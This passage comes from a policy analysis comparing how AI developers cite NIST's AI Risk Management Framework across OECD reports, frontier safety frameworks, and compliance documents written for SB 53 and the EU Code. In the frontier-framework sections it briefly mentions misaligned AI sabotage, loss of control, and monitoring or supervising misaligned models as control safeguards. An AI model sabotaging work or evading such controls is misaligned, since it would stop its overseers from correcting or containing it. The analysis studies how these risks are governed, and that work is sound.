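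Both companies refer to the AI RMF in other publications, so its absence from their OECD answers is not good evidence that they ignore it.

### Severe risks and the origins of policy

The common questions are most useful for showing where companies stop citing the AI RMF. Under 1a, Google describes its NIST-based taxonomy, which covers safety, privacy, security and transparency, but it doesn't mention NIST when it describes its Frontier Safety Framework, which is built on "Critical Capability Levels". OpenAI makes a similar division. It uses its Preparedness Framework for the most dangerous capabilities and a separate "enterprise risk framework" for everything from legal compliance to reputation, and it aligns only the second with "NIST". Amazon defines its risks entirely by the thresholds in its frontier framework, so its answer doesn't cover the kind of risk for which the others cite NIST.

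One would expect this if companies cite the AI RMF only where it is useful. OpenAI's enterprise framework does sort risks into those within its tolerance, those needing mitigation and those above tolerance, which is close to what NIST recommends. But OpenAI doesn't state the limits in its answer, and the concept of risk tolerance is common well beyond NIST.

Question 4a comes closest to asking where a company's policies came from, and none of the five companies mentions NIST in its answer. Microsoft says its Frontier Governance Framework "originated from" the Seoul commitments, which it and fifteen other organisations made in May 2024. It also says it wrote new policies in 2024 to prepare for the EU's AI Act. Google says its Frontier Safety Framework follows an approach to capability scaling that the UK's AI Safety Institute proposed. OpenAI cites its Preparedness Framework and a safety committee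 of its board. Anthropic cites its Responsible Scaling Policy and its legal status as a public benefit corporation. Amazon describes a central governance team.

Microsoft and Google both credit a government-backed initiative other than NIST's for their frontier frameworks. These are the companies' own accounts, written after the fact, and it is flattering for a company to say that its policy answers a call from governments. Still, both could have credited NIST as well, since they name the AI RMF elsewhere in the same submissions.

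Similar wording is weak evidence that a developer took an idea from NIST. Under 1a, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate. This is very close to NIST's advice that development should cease until an organisation can manage unacceptable risks, but the promise belongs to the framework that Microsoft traces to Seoul.

### The OECD's reading of the answers

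For *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), the OECD analysed submissions from 20 organisations. Amazon's submission arrived a month too late to be included. In its announcement, the OECD (2025) stressed that many respondents were developing more sophisticated ways to test their systems, including adversarial testing and tools that use AI.

In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) identified an emphasis on EU legislation as one of the trends in the OECD's analysis, with respondents describing it as a source for their approach to governance. Microsoft's answer about the AI Act is consistent with this. A law with penalties gives a company a stronger reason to rewrite its policies than voluntary guidance does.

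Three of the five large developers name the AI RMF under 4h, and the same three also name ISO/IEC 42001, its main international rival. Microsoft and Google report that some of their products are certified to the ISO standard, but only their own statements support their use of the AI RMF.

Comparing all the respondents is harder. Hersey notes that the reports vary widely, partly because the questionnaire has little structure. The OECD acknowledges in *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* that its broad definition of advanced AI sometimes limits comparison, since small teams adapting existing models answered the same questionnaire as the companies that build the largest ones.

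### A questionnaire that nobody can fail

The answers are public, dated and attributed, so critics can hold a company to what it wrote and notice, for example, the gap between Google's "aligned to" and its "follow". But the OECD lists a company whatever it writes. Amazon, which wrote one sentence on standards, got the same listing as Microsoft, which submitted 60 pages. The questions are also easy to answer favorably. The OECD asks whether a company uses standards, but not which recommendations it rejected or what it would have done differently without them.

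The submissions are also not independent of the annual reports. Google cites its annual report as the evidence for its claim about NIST. Microsoft seems to have pasted in passages drafted for its annual report. Its answer on research refers to "the Measurement section earlier in this report", but the questionnaire has no such section. Microsoft was then preparing its 2025 annual report, which does have a part on measurement. Counting both documents as evidence that Microsoft works in NIST's terms could therefore mean counting the same text twice.

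The OECD has since produced a second version of the questionnaire. Microsoft, itself a respondent, contributed to the informal task force that developed it, according to IT Brief Australia. Involving companies is reasonable because they know what they can realistically report, but they also have little reason to propose questions that would embarrass them. The OECD says version 2.0 is meant to bring in more kinds of organisation, including those that deploy AI without developing it. In its description of the new version, the OECD mentions no change to the questions about standards.

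The OECD could make question 4h much more useful by asking which AI RMF subcategories a company applies, to which products, and what the company changed as a result. Companies could still reply that they use standards "as helpful", but that answer would look much worse next to a competitor's list of subcategories.

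## Voluntary safety frameworks for the most capable models

Google and OpenAI cited NIST in their OECD answers, but for severe risks they described their frontier safety frameworks instead. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's current framework mentions the AI RMF, although OpenAI's does mention two NIST publications on security.

In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of voluntary safety policies for the most capable models. Its paper *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published one. The first three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Their policies have been revised the most times, and later developers could draw on them.

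### From a severe risk to a release decision

A developer starts by choosing a few dangers to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause harm on that scale and tests can measure it. The harm must also be something people could not have caused with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

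The other two companies' frameworks cover different risks, so a model could cross a threshold at one company that another doesn't have. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI has demoted to an area for further research, and large-scale manipulation of people, which OpenAI handles under other policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their developers did not intend). It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

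Developers then set a capability threshold for each danger. OpenAI uses two levels. A model is "High" in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering process itself once connected to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind maps the main foreseeable routes to a catastrophe and defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one. In April 2026 it added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but less than severe.

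The developer then tests the model to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. For this reason, OpenAI uses a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best supporting software available. OpenAI runs automated tests first, having decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or red teaming by experts. It treats even a thorough result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because outsiders may later find better ways to use the model. Google DeepMind handles the same uncertainty with "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

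A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. OpenAI picks a safeguard for every plausible route to harm, along with a way to measure how well it works and a result it has to achieve. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI might monitor requests, train the model to refuse harmful ones, or limit access to trusted customers. It might also cut off a misaligned model's internet access or have another AI system supervise it. OpenAI also has to protect the model's weights, because a thief who had these numerical parameters could run the model without the safeguards.

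Finally, the frameworks assign responsibility for decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision, and a board committee can review decisions and demand reports. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company's regular Risk Reports are adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from competitors' models, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

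### Astra reaches the Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI's model Astra was close to the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. OpenAI said the model required stronger safeguards.

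Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards such a model needs. It had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so the rewrite was no surprise. But the timing was awkward, because OpenAI was working out the rules for its most dangerous class of model just as it had a strong commercial reason to release one.

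### Where the steps match NIST's functions

Most of this sequence has a counterpart in the AI RMF.

| Step | Closest AI RMF item | What the developers add |
|---|---|---|
| Name a severe risk | The Map function, which covers what could go wrong | A short list of catastrophic dangers |
| Set a capability threshold | None | A level of ability that triggers safeguards |
| Test the model | MEASURE 2.6: regular safety evaluation | Tests that try to draw out the model's full ability |
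| Apply safeguards | MANAGE 1.3: responses to high-priority risks | Safeguards chosen for particular routes to harm |
| Decide on release | MANAGE 1.1: whether to proceed | Named decision-makers and rules for escalation |

A capability threshold differs from the risk tolerance that NIST asks organisations to document under MAP 1.5. The threshold describes what a model can do without safeguards, while the tolerance is the amount of risk the company will accept once safeguards are in place. A developer can release a model that has crossed a threshold if its safeguards are good enough, so it still has to define what counts as good enough.

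The three companies are vague about how much risk they will tolerate. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google DeepMind requires an "acceptable level" of remaining risk and concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. None of these phrases specifies how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the company held a model back. OpenAI's figures for deaths and dollars define the size of the harm, not its acceptable probability. The developers have supplied the trigger that NIST left out, but they define their risk tolerance about as loosely as NIST permits.

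A company's tolerance for risk can also depend on what its competitors do. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind considers other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk from misuse is acceptable, on the grounds that its own release adds little risk if similar models already have few protections.

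NIST lets organisations set their own risk tolerance, so it doesn't rule this out. But the framework's strictest passage, which calls for development to cease safely when a system presents unacceptable risk, makes no exception for competition. Anthropic's policy used to be closer to that passage than it is now. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, provided for deleting a model's weights if the company could not secure them by other means.

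Anthropic replaced this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a response to more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues more specifically that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

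This is a serious argument, and Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total. But a company that followed NIST's passage literally would have to stop when a risk was unacceptable, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic could avoid this conflict by judging that the benefits make the risk acceptable, and nothing in the AI RMF would prevent it from doing so.

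### Which sources the developers credit

The table compares what the policies cite. It includes two versions of Anthropic's because the citations changed so much between them.

| Policy | Version and date | Names the AI RMF? | NIST security standards | Other sources credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.2, May 2025 | Not in its rules on testing and safeguards | SP 800-53 and the Secure Software Development Framework | METR, the White House and Seoul commitments, RAND, ISO 42001 |
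| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | No | None | RAND's security levels |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | No | SP 800-53 and SP 800-218 | Anthropic, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, ISO 27001 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Not in its overview or risk management process | None in those parts | The UK government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum |

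OpenAI says its security practices align with NIST's SP 800-53, but it mentions SP 800-218, the Secure Software Development Framework, only because NIST's AI updates to it might prove useful. Both documents deal with keeping intruders out of computer systems and software. They offer no guidance on whether a model is too dangerous to release, so citing them does not count as citing part of the AI RMF.

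The developers mostly credit one another, along with METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI notes in footnotes that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed its five criteria for choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI would probably have added a similar footnote if it had knowingly taken a criterion or a type of report from the AI RMF, so the absence of one is modest evidence that it didn't.

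Frequent revision may also be part of the reason. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. The NIST framework remained at version 1.0 throughout. A developer that changes its thresholds every few months would find it easier to borrow from a competitor's latest policy than from a text written in 2022.

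### A missing name is weak evidence of disuse

A company that stops citing guidance may still follow it. In May 2025, Anthropic said that the security for its more dangerous models should align "where appropriate" with a list of existing guidance, including SP 800-53. By July 2026, it had removed the whole list, explaining that it now finds fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. But it also promises to maintain or improve the protections it adopted under the older rules, so it may follow SP 800-53 as closely as before.

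In the 2025 list, Anthropic included ISO 42001, the main international alternative to the AI RMF, under guidance on securing model weights. It was evidently willing to cite a general AI governance standard in its frontier policy, but it chose the one that offers certification, which the AI RMF does not.

NIST's work may have influenced Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework indirectly. Google DeepMind says it identifies severe risks partly with the help of "internal risk taxonomies", and Google told the OECD that its risk taxonomy builds on the AI RMF. If that taxonomy is one of them, the Frontier Safety Framework draws on NIST's work without citing it. The connection is hard to see, however, because Google's taxonomy covers broad areas such as privacy and transparency, whereas the Frontier Safety Framework deals with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research.

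OpenAI has gone further and claimed a connection, though in a different document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to explain the company's compliance with new laws, says that OpenAI's approach to frontier risks is "informed by" standards including the AI RMF, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of that approach (OpenAI, 2026). This could mean that the AI RMF influenced the Preparedness Framework all along. But a footnote in the Preparedness Framework itself would have been much better evidence, because OpenAI made this claim more than a year after publishing version 2 of that framework, in a document for which regulators are an obvious audience.

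### Is the AI RMF too general for catastrophic risk?

The most charitable explanation for why these frameworks don't mention the AI RMF is that it offers little help in setting a threshold for biological weapons. NIST wrote it for banks as much as for AI laboratories. A team deciding whether a model gives novices too much help needs a detailed account of how an attack would unfold, experts who can design tests for each stage, and a way to get past the model's refusals. The AI RMF's guidance to determine and document risk tolerance doesn't explain where to set the threshold.

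The security citations support this explanation. OpenAI cites NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls that an engineer can put in place, and Anthropic cited it until 2026. These companies seem to have used NIST's publications where the advice was concrete, rather than simply ignoring NIST.

Yet Anthropic's own policy has become steadily more general. According to its change log, in October 2024 Anthropic made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". It also dropped some specific testing rules, such as using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, because it had found that particular methods could become outdated. In 2026 it replaced lists of required controls for future models with the "strong argument" standard. NIST gave much the same reasons for leaving approved tests out of the AI RMF, and also used the term "outcome-focused". If generality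 disqualifies a framework from dealing with catastrophic risk, Anthropic's current policy has some of the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment, and would prefer that third parties eventually judge the arguments.

Anthropic is general about methods, but it says which dangers matter and roughly what a model would have to do to cause them. NIST leaves both to the organisation, which explains why developers needed something more than the AI RMF.

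That doesn't explain why developers left the AI RMF out of their safety frameworks. A developer could have written a NIST profile for frontier models, recorded its thresholds alongside its risk tolerance under MAP 1.5, and listed its tests under MEASURE 2.6. This would have taken little work, and readers could then have compared the companies item by item.

### Did developers pass over established risk management?

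A less charitable explanation is that the developers built their own practices and paid too little attention to what other industries already knew about managing danger. Their citations are consistent with this explanation. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic and OpenAI, OpenAI cites Anthropic and Meta, and all of them refer to the Frontier Model Forum or METR in at least one version of their frameworks.

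Some features of the policies depart from established risk management, which usually separates the people who profit from a risk from the people who judge it. At OpenAI, the chief executive has the final say below the board, and the company states that its Safety Advisory Group can't "filibuster". Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk rest largely on its own judgment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the April 2026 update, criticises this reliance and calls the new governance section thin, but considers the update an improvement overall.

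But following the AI RMF wouldn't have fixed any of these problems, because NIST doesn't require a safety committee to have a veto and it accepts internal assessors. Someone who thinks the frontier frameworks lack rigour should want developers to adopt a stricter standard than NIST's.

Anthropic's rules for outside review are more demanding than NIST's. Reviewers of its Risk Reports cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. However, a full review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk.

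The developers have also borrowed from older industries, though rather late. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate, and aviation and nuclear power already use them. Anthropic says that safety cases inspired some of its 2024 changes, and Google DeepMind uses one to assess the remaining risk when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice. Google DeepMind's process also runs from inherent risk through residual risk to risk acceptance, which are standard terms in bank risk management. These terms are too widely used to point to NIST in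 particular, but they are good evidence that developers have not ignored risk management as a field.

The AI RMF contains no thresholds, so comparing thresholds can't show which explanation is better. Governance rules are a fairer test, because NIST devotes an entire function of the framework to policies and lines of responsibility. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote detailed rules on who decides, how staff can report violations and what the board gets to see. Neither company credits NIST for these rules, and the AI RMF can hardly have been too general to help with them. But companies seldom credit anyone for ordinary management practice, and OpenAI's appendix on decision-making cites no outside source. The drafters probably modelled their thresholds on one another's policies, based their governance on normal corporate practice and turned to NIST when they needed a list of security controls.

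## Documents written to meet California and EU law

OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI (the developer of the Grok models) each name the AI RMF in a document they wrote to comply with new laws. OpenAI's current voluntary policy for severe risks doesn't name it, and neither does Anthropic's. Microsoft's case is the most informative because it published versions of its framework both before and after the laws.

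### The standards clause in SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models, SB 1047, and convened a working group to propose another approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

California's law covers models that a developer trains with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. The first topic listed is how the developer incorporates "national standards,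 international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) doesn't mention NIST, ISO or any particular standard, though commentators often bring up the AI RMF when they explain its clause on standards. The AI RMF is an obvious candidate for a national standard, but a developer could instead cite SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls.

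The clause also requires little. A developer has to describe how it approaches incorporating standards, but the law doesn't require any particular standard or a minimum number. A company that wrote "we review new standards every year and adopt the useful ones" would have described an approach. It's less clear whether a company that had adopted no standards would comply, since "incorporating" seems to imply adopting at least one.

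Industry best practices are an especially loose category. In its findings, the Legislature treats publishing frontier AI frameworks as "an industry best practice". A developer that borrowed its thresholds from a competitor could therefore argue that it had incorporated best practice without consulting any NIST document.

Another part of the same California law can give federal guidance legal force. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal guidance on incident reporting as a substitute for California's own rules if it is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses to follow the federal guidance and then fails to meet it violates state law. The standards clause has no such mechanism, so the AI RMF remains voluntary in California, as it is elsewhere.

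### Penalties and false statements

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish a compliant framework, fails to report a serious incident, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited false statement. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for large developers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

A compliance framework differs from a voluntary policy mainly in that the developer must follow it. If a developer promises a test in its compliance framework and then skips it, California can seek a penalty. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as violating one's own framework "remains legally unclear".

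SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

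The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own standards. The group wants any federal version to let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards.

### What the EU and New York add

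Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise these frameworks, says signatories must also assess their framework at least once a year and send the office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed.

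The Code is more specific than SB 53 about what goes into a framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a compliant document might look like. Its imaginary developer always assesses four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For every risk, the developer identifies possible harms, analyses them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

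METR based the August 2025 draft mainly on the Code and added material from SB 53 in November. The November draft quotes California's standards clause in a footnote to a sentence about meeting the requirements of the Code and SB 53. This placement suggests that METR thought following the Code might itself satisfy the clause. A developer that relied on the Code in this way wouldn't need to mention NIST.

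New York's RAISE Act is a second state law on frontier models. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, but New York later amended it to be closer to California's law. The change fits the findings of *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. It found that the most restrictive state proposals had failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

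### Microsoft's framework before and after the laws

Microsoft published its first Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, about seven months before California enacted SB 53. The framework credits the Seoul commitments on its opening pages. Its security passage cites two NIST publications, SP 800-53 and SP 800-218, along with the auditing standard SOC 2 and guidance on protecting model weights, but the framework never names the AI RMF. The closing chapter, on collaboration and learning, cites no general AI standards, though it would have been a natural place for them.

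In the February 2026 version, Microsoft kept the list of security standards and added a paragraph to the closing chapter, promising to highlight how it is aligning its framework and products with "relevant international, national, or industry consensus best practices and standards". The paragraph covers every category in California's clause. For international standards, Microsoft cites its ISO/IEC 42001 certification. For national standards, it says it "leverages" the AI RMF when it develops and deploys generative AI, and it lists the four functions. For industry practice, it cites reports by the Frontier Model Forum. It also mentions RAND's security levels as a benchmark for protecting "unreleased model weights", a phrase that also appears in SB 53's list of topics.

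Microsoft describes the new version in its change log as a "one year update following finalization of" the EU Code, the RAISE Act and SB 53. The table compares some of the changes with the legal rules they resemble.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Similar legal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI standards | None named | ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF | SB 53's standards clause |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | SB 53 and the EU Code: at least once a year |
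| Publication of changes | At the time of adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days for material changes | SB 53: within 30 days |
| Models covered | Those with expected frontier capabilities or more than 10^26 operations in pre-training | Those covered by EU, California or New York law, and some heavily fine-tuned models | The laws' own definitions |
| Tracked risks | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation | The four risks in the EU Code |

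Several of these changes affected what Microsoft's staff have to do and when, and not all of them made the framework stricter. Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements every six months and now promises to do so at least once a year, the legal minimum. It also used to repeat its in-depth tests of a model's dangerous capabilities at least every six months, but now repeats them only if the model's risk profile changes materially. Microsoft attributes the change in testing to unnamed "emerging industry standards".

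Some changes are mostly nominal. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, but it gives no capability thresholds for either and says it is still researching how to evaluate them.

Microsoft also cites the AI RMF more as a label, without connecting it to any threshold, test or safeguard in the document. The company's claim is about generative AI in general, not about how the AI RMF helped it decide when a model is too dangerous to release. A footnote links to Microsoft's annual Responsible AI Transparency Report, which does explain how the company uses the framework's functions. On the five-step scale, this citation is at the second step and the one in the linked report is at the third.

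The change log doesn't list the new paragraph, which presumably belongs under "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency". Zhu found that the log fully identified only three of 21 material changes to Microsoft's commitments, leaving 86% unidentified or only partly identified. This was the highest share among the eight revisions for which a developer had published an explanation and Zhu had calculated a rate. Zhu relied heavily on language models to classify the changes, and no second person coded them independently, so the exact percentage matters less than the large gap between the changes made and those the log fully identified.

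### Did the law cause the citation?

SB 53 very probably prompted Microsoft to add the paragraph. Microsoft says the revision followed the new laws. The paragraph's wording is also close to that of the standards clause, and it gives an example for each of the clause's three categories.

Microsoft's use of the AI RMF predates the law. The company organised its 2024 annual report around NIST's functions and told the OECD in 2025 that it used the framework. Even the February 2025 version of its Frontier Governance Framework describes the company's overall approach as "mapping, measuring, and mitigating risks". There is no sign that the law changed anything about Microsoft's use of the AI RMF except where the company cited it.

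Microsoft did not ignore the AI RMF, although the February 2025 document does not name it.

The comparison is limited evidence even about the citation. It covers one revision by one company, and Microsoft could have added the paragraph anyway to make the document consistent with its annual report. California's clause and the EU Code also took effect too close together for us to separate their influence by date alone, though the wording points to California. A better test would be to look at developers that revised their frameworks in the same months but fell outside SB 53. If they also added paragraphs on national and international standards, the cause would have to be something broader, such as a change in industry fashion.

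### OpenAI's separate compliance document

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 instead of rewriting its Preparedness Framework for the new laws. OpenAI uses the new document as the framework that SB 53 requires and as a public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code.

The document mentions the AI RMF only once, in the introduction's "informed by" sentence, which also names ISO 42001 and frontier safety laws. OpenAI then credits industry best practices and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. Like Microsoft, OpenAI covers all three of California's categories.

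Nothing later in the document refers to a NIST function or subcategory, and the main elements have other recognisable sources:

- OpenAI's examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Those figures come from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The Preparedness Framework sets the bar far higher.
- The four risk categories match the EU Code's, as do the steps of identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding whether to accept it.
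- The upper tiers for biological and chemical weapons match the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework.
- OpenAI promises to publish material updates with justifications within 30 days, the deadline in SB 53.

Some of OpenAI's procedures are consistent with NIST's advice in MEASURE 2.6 and MANAGE 1.1. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. It also documents why it considers a risk acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. But the EU Code's process includes a decision on risk acceptance too, and OpenAI uses the Code's term for that decision. A reader therefore can't tell what, if anything, the AI RMF contributed to these procedures.

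OpenAI's full framework under the EU Code might contain more about NIST than the public summary does. The company could have a table that links each procedure to an AI RMF item, but it would have little reason to keep such a table secret, since a list of NIST subcategories wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or steal a model.

OpenAI's Legal function oversees updates to the document and decides which are necessary. Safety and security leaders can propose changes, and material updates go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. It makes sense for lawyers to be in charge of a compliance document, and their role doesn't make its contents untrue. However, the sentence about NIST is weaker evidence of how OpenAI's safety researchers work, because the company had a legal reason to include it.

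The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's working policy, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires. The compliance document refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions.

### xAI claims more

xAI's policy acquired its current name as SB 53 approached. The August 2025 version was xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which the company abbreviated to "RMF". Despite the abbreviation, this was xAI's own policy on malicious use and loss of control, and not a version of NIST's framework. Two days before the law took effect, the company updated the policy as xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which is close to the statute's own term, and declared that it complied with SB 53.

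In the current version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated 30 June 2026, xAI says that it "references" standards such as the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, evaluates them during annual reviews, and integrates them into its benchmarks and safeguards. This is a much stronger claim than OpenAI's "informed by" because it describes a recurring activity and a result.

The claim is also puzzling because the AI RMF doesn't contain any benchmarks. xAI could have used it to decide which risks needed a benchmark, but it doesn't identify a benchmark or safeguard that came from the framework. xAI is more specific about security, basing its information security standards on NIST 800-171, a set of requirements for protecting sensitive government information on outside organisations' systems. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI seems to have found NIST's security publications easier to use than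 its AI framework.

xAI's wording deserves some caution because part of it matches OpenAI's exactly. Two consecutive sentences about how the company weighs remaining risk appear in both companies' documents, including a promise to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI defines such tiers. xAI's sections on identifying, analysing and accepting risks don't. xAI may have copied the passage from OpenAI, whose document came out a month earlier, or both companies may have used the same template. Either way, a sentence in a compliance framework isn't always a description that a company wrote about its own practice.

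xAI hasn't explained when or why it decided to cite these standards. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the June 2026 revision and found no published account of them. SB 53 requires a justification when a developer materially modifies its framework, but it doesn't define "material modification". Zhu counted changes to individual commitments, whereas the law is concerned with the framework as a whole, so the count alone doesn't prove a violation.

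### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. The company was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said in its announcement that the framework serves SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary statement of what best practice should be. OpenAI divides its documents in much the same way.

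The announcement of Anthropic's compliance framework describes its risk categories, capability tiers, security measures and incident response, but does not identify the standards Anthropic incorporates. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says it works with NIST "to strengthen its AI Risk Management Framework" and has contributed research insights to the Playbook. It also reports achieving the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. Neither the announcement nor the hub establishes whether the compliance framework names the AI RMF.

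Readers also have trouble following how the document has changed. According to Zhu, Anthropic had produced four versions by July 2026 and had withdrawn the first three from the portal where it hosts the framework. Its changelog describes the revisions, but the public can't check those descriptions against the old texts. Outsiders therefore can't verify whether Anthropic added or removed a reference to a national standard.

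Zhu found that Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to its compliance framework in February 2026, and that its explanation of the new policy didn't connect these commitments to the compliance framework. Someone who read only the voluntary policy could therefore underestimate Anthropic's security commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that published fuller versions of their frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. Meta's revision was particularly large, with 57 new commitments by Zhu's count. But longer frameworks don't necessarily cite NIST, and Zhu didn't count citations of standards.

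The evidence on how developers answer the standards clause therefore comes from Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which all cite the AI RMF together with ISO/IEC 42001. This suggests a common response to the law, but three companies are too few to show that the whole industry responded this way. The evidence doesn't establish what Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta say about national standards in their compliance frameworks.

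### Could "informed by" be false under SB 53?

The ban on false statements covers OpenAI's sentence because it describes the company's "approach to mitigating frontier AI safety risks", which is a statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

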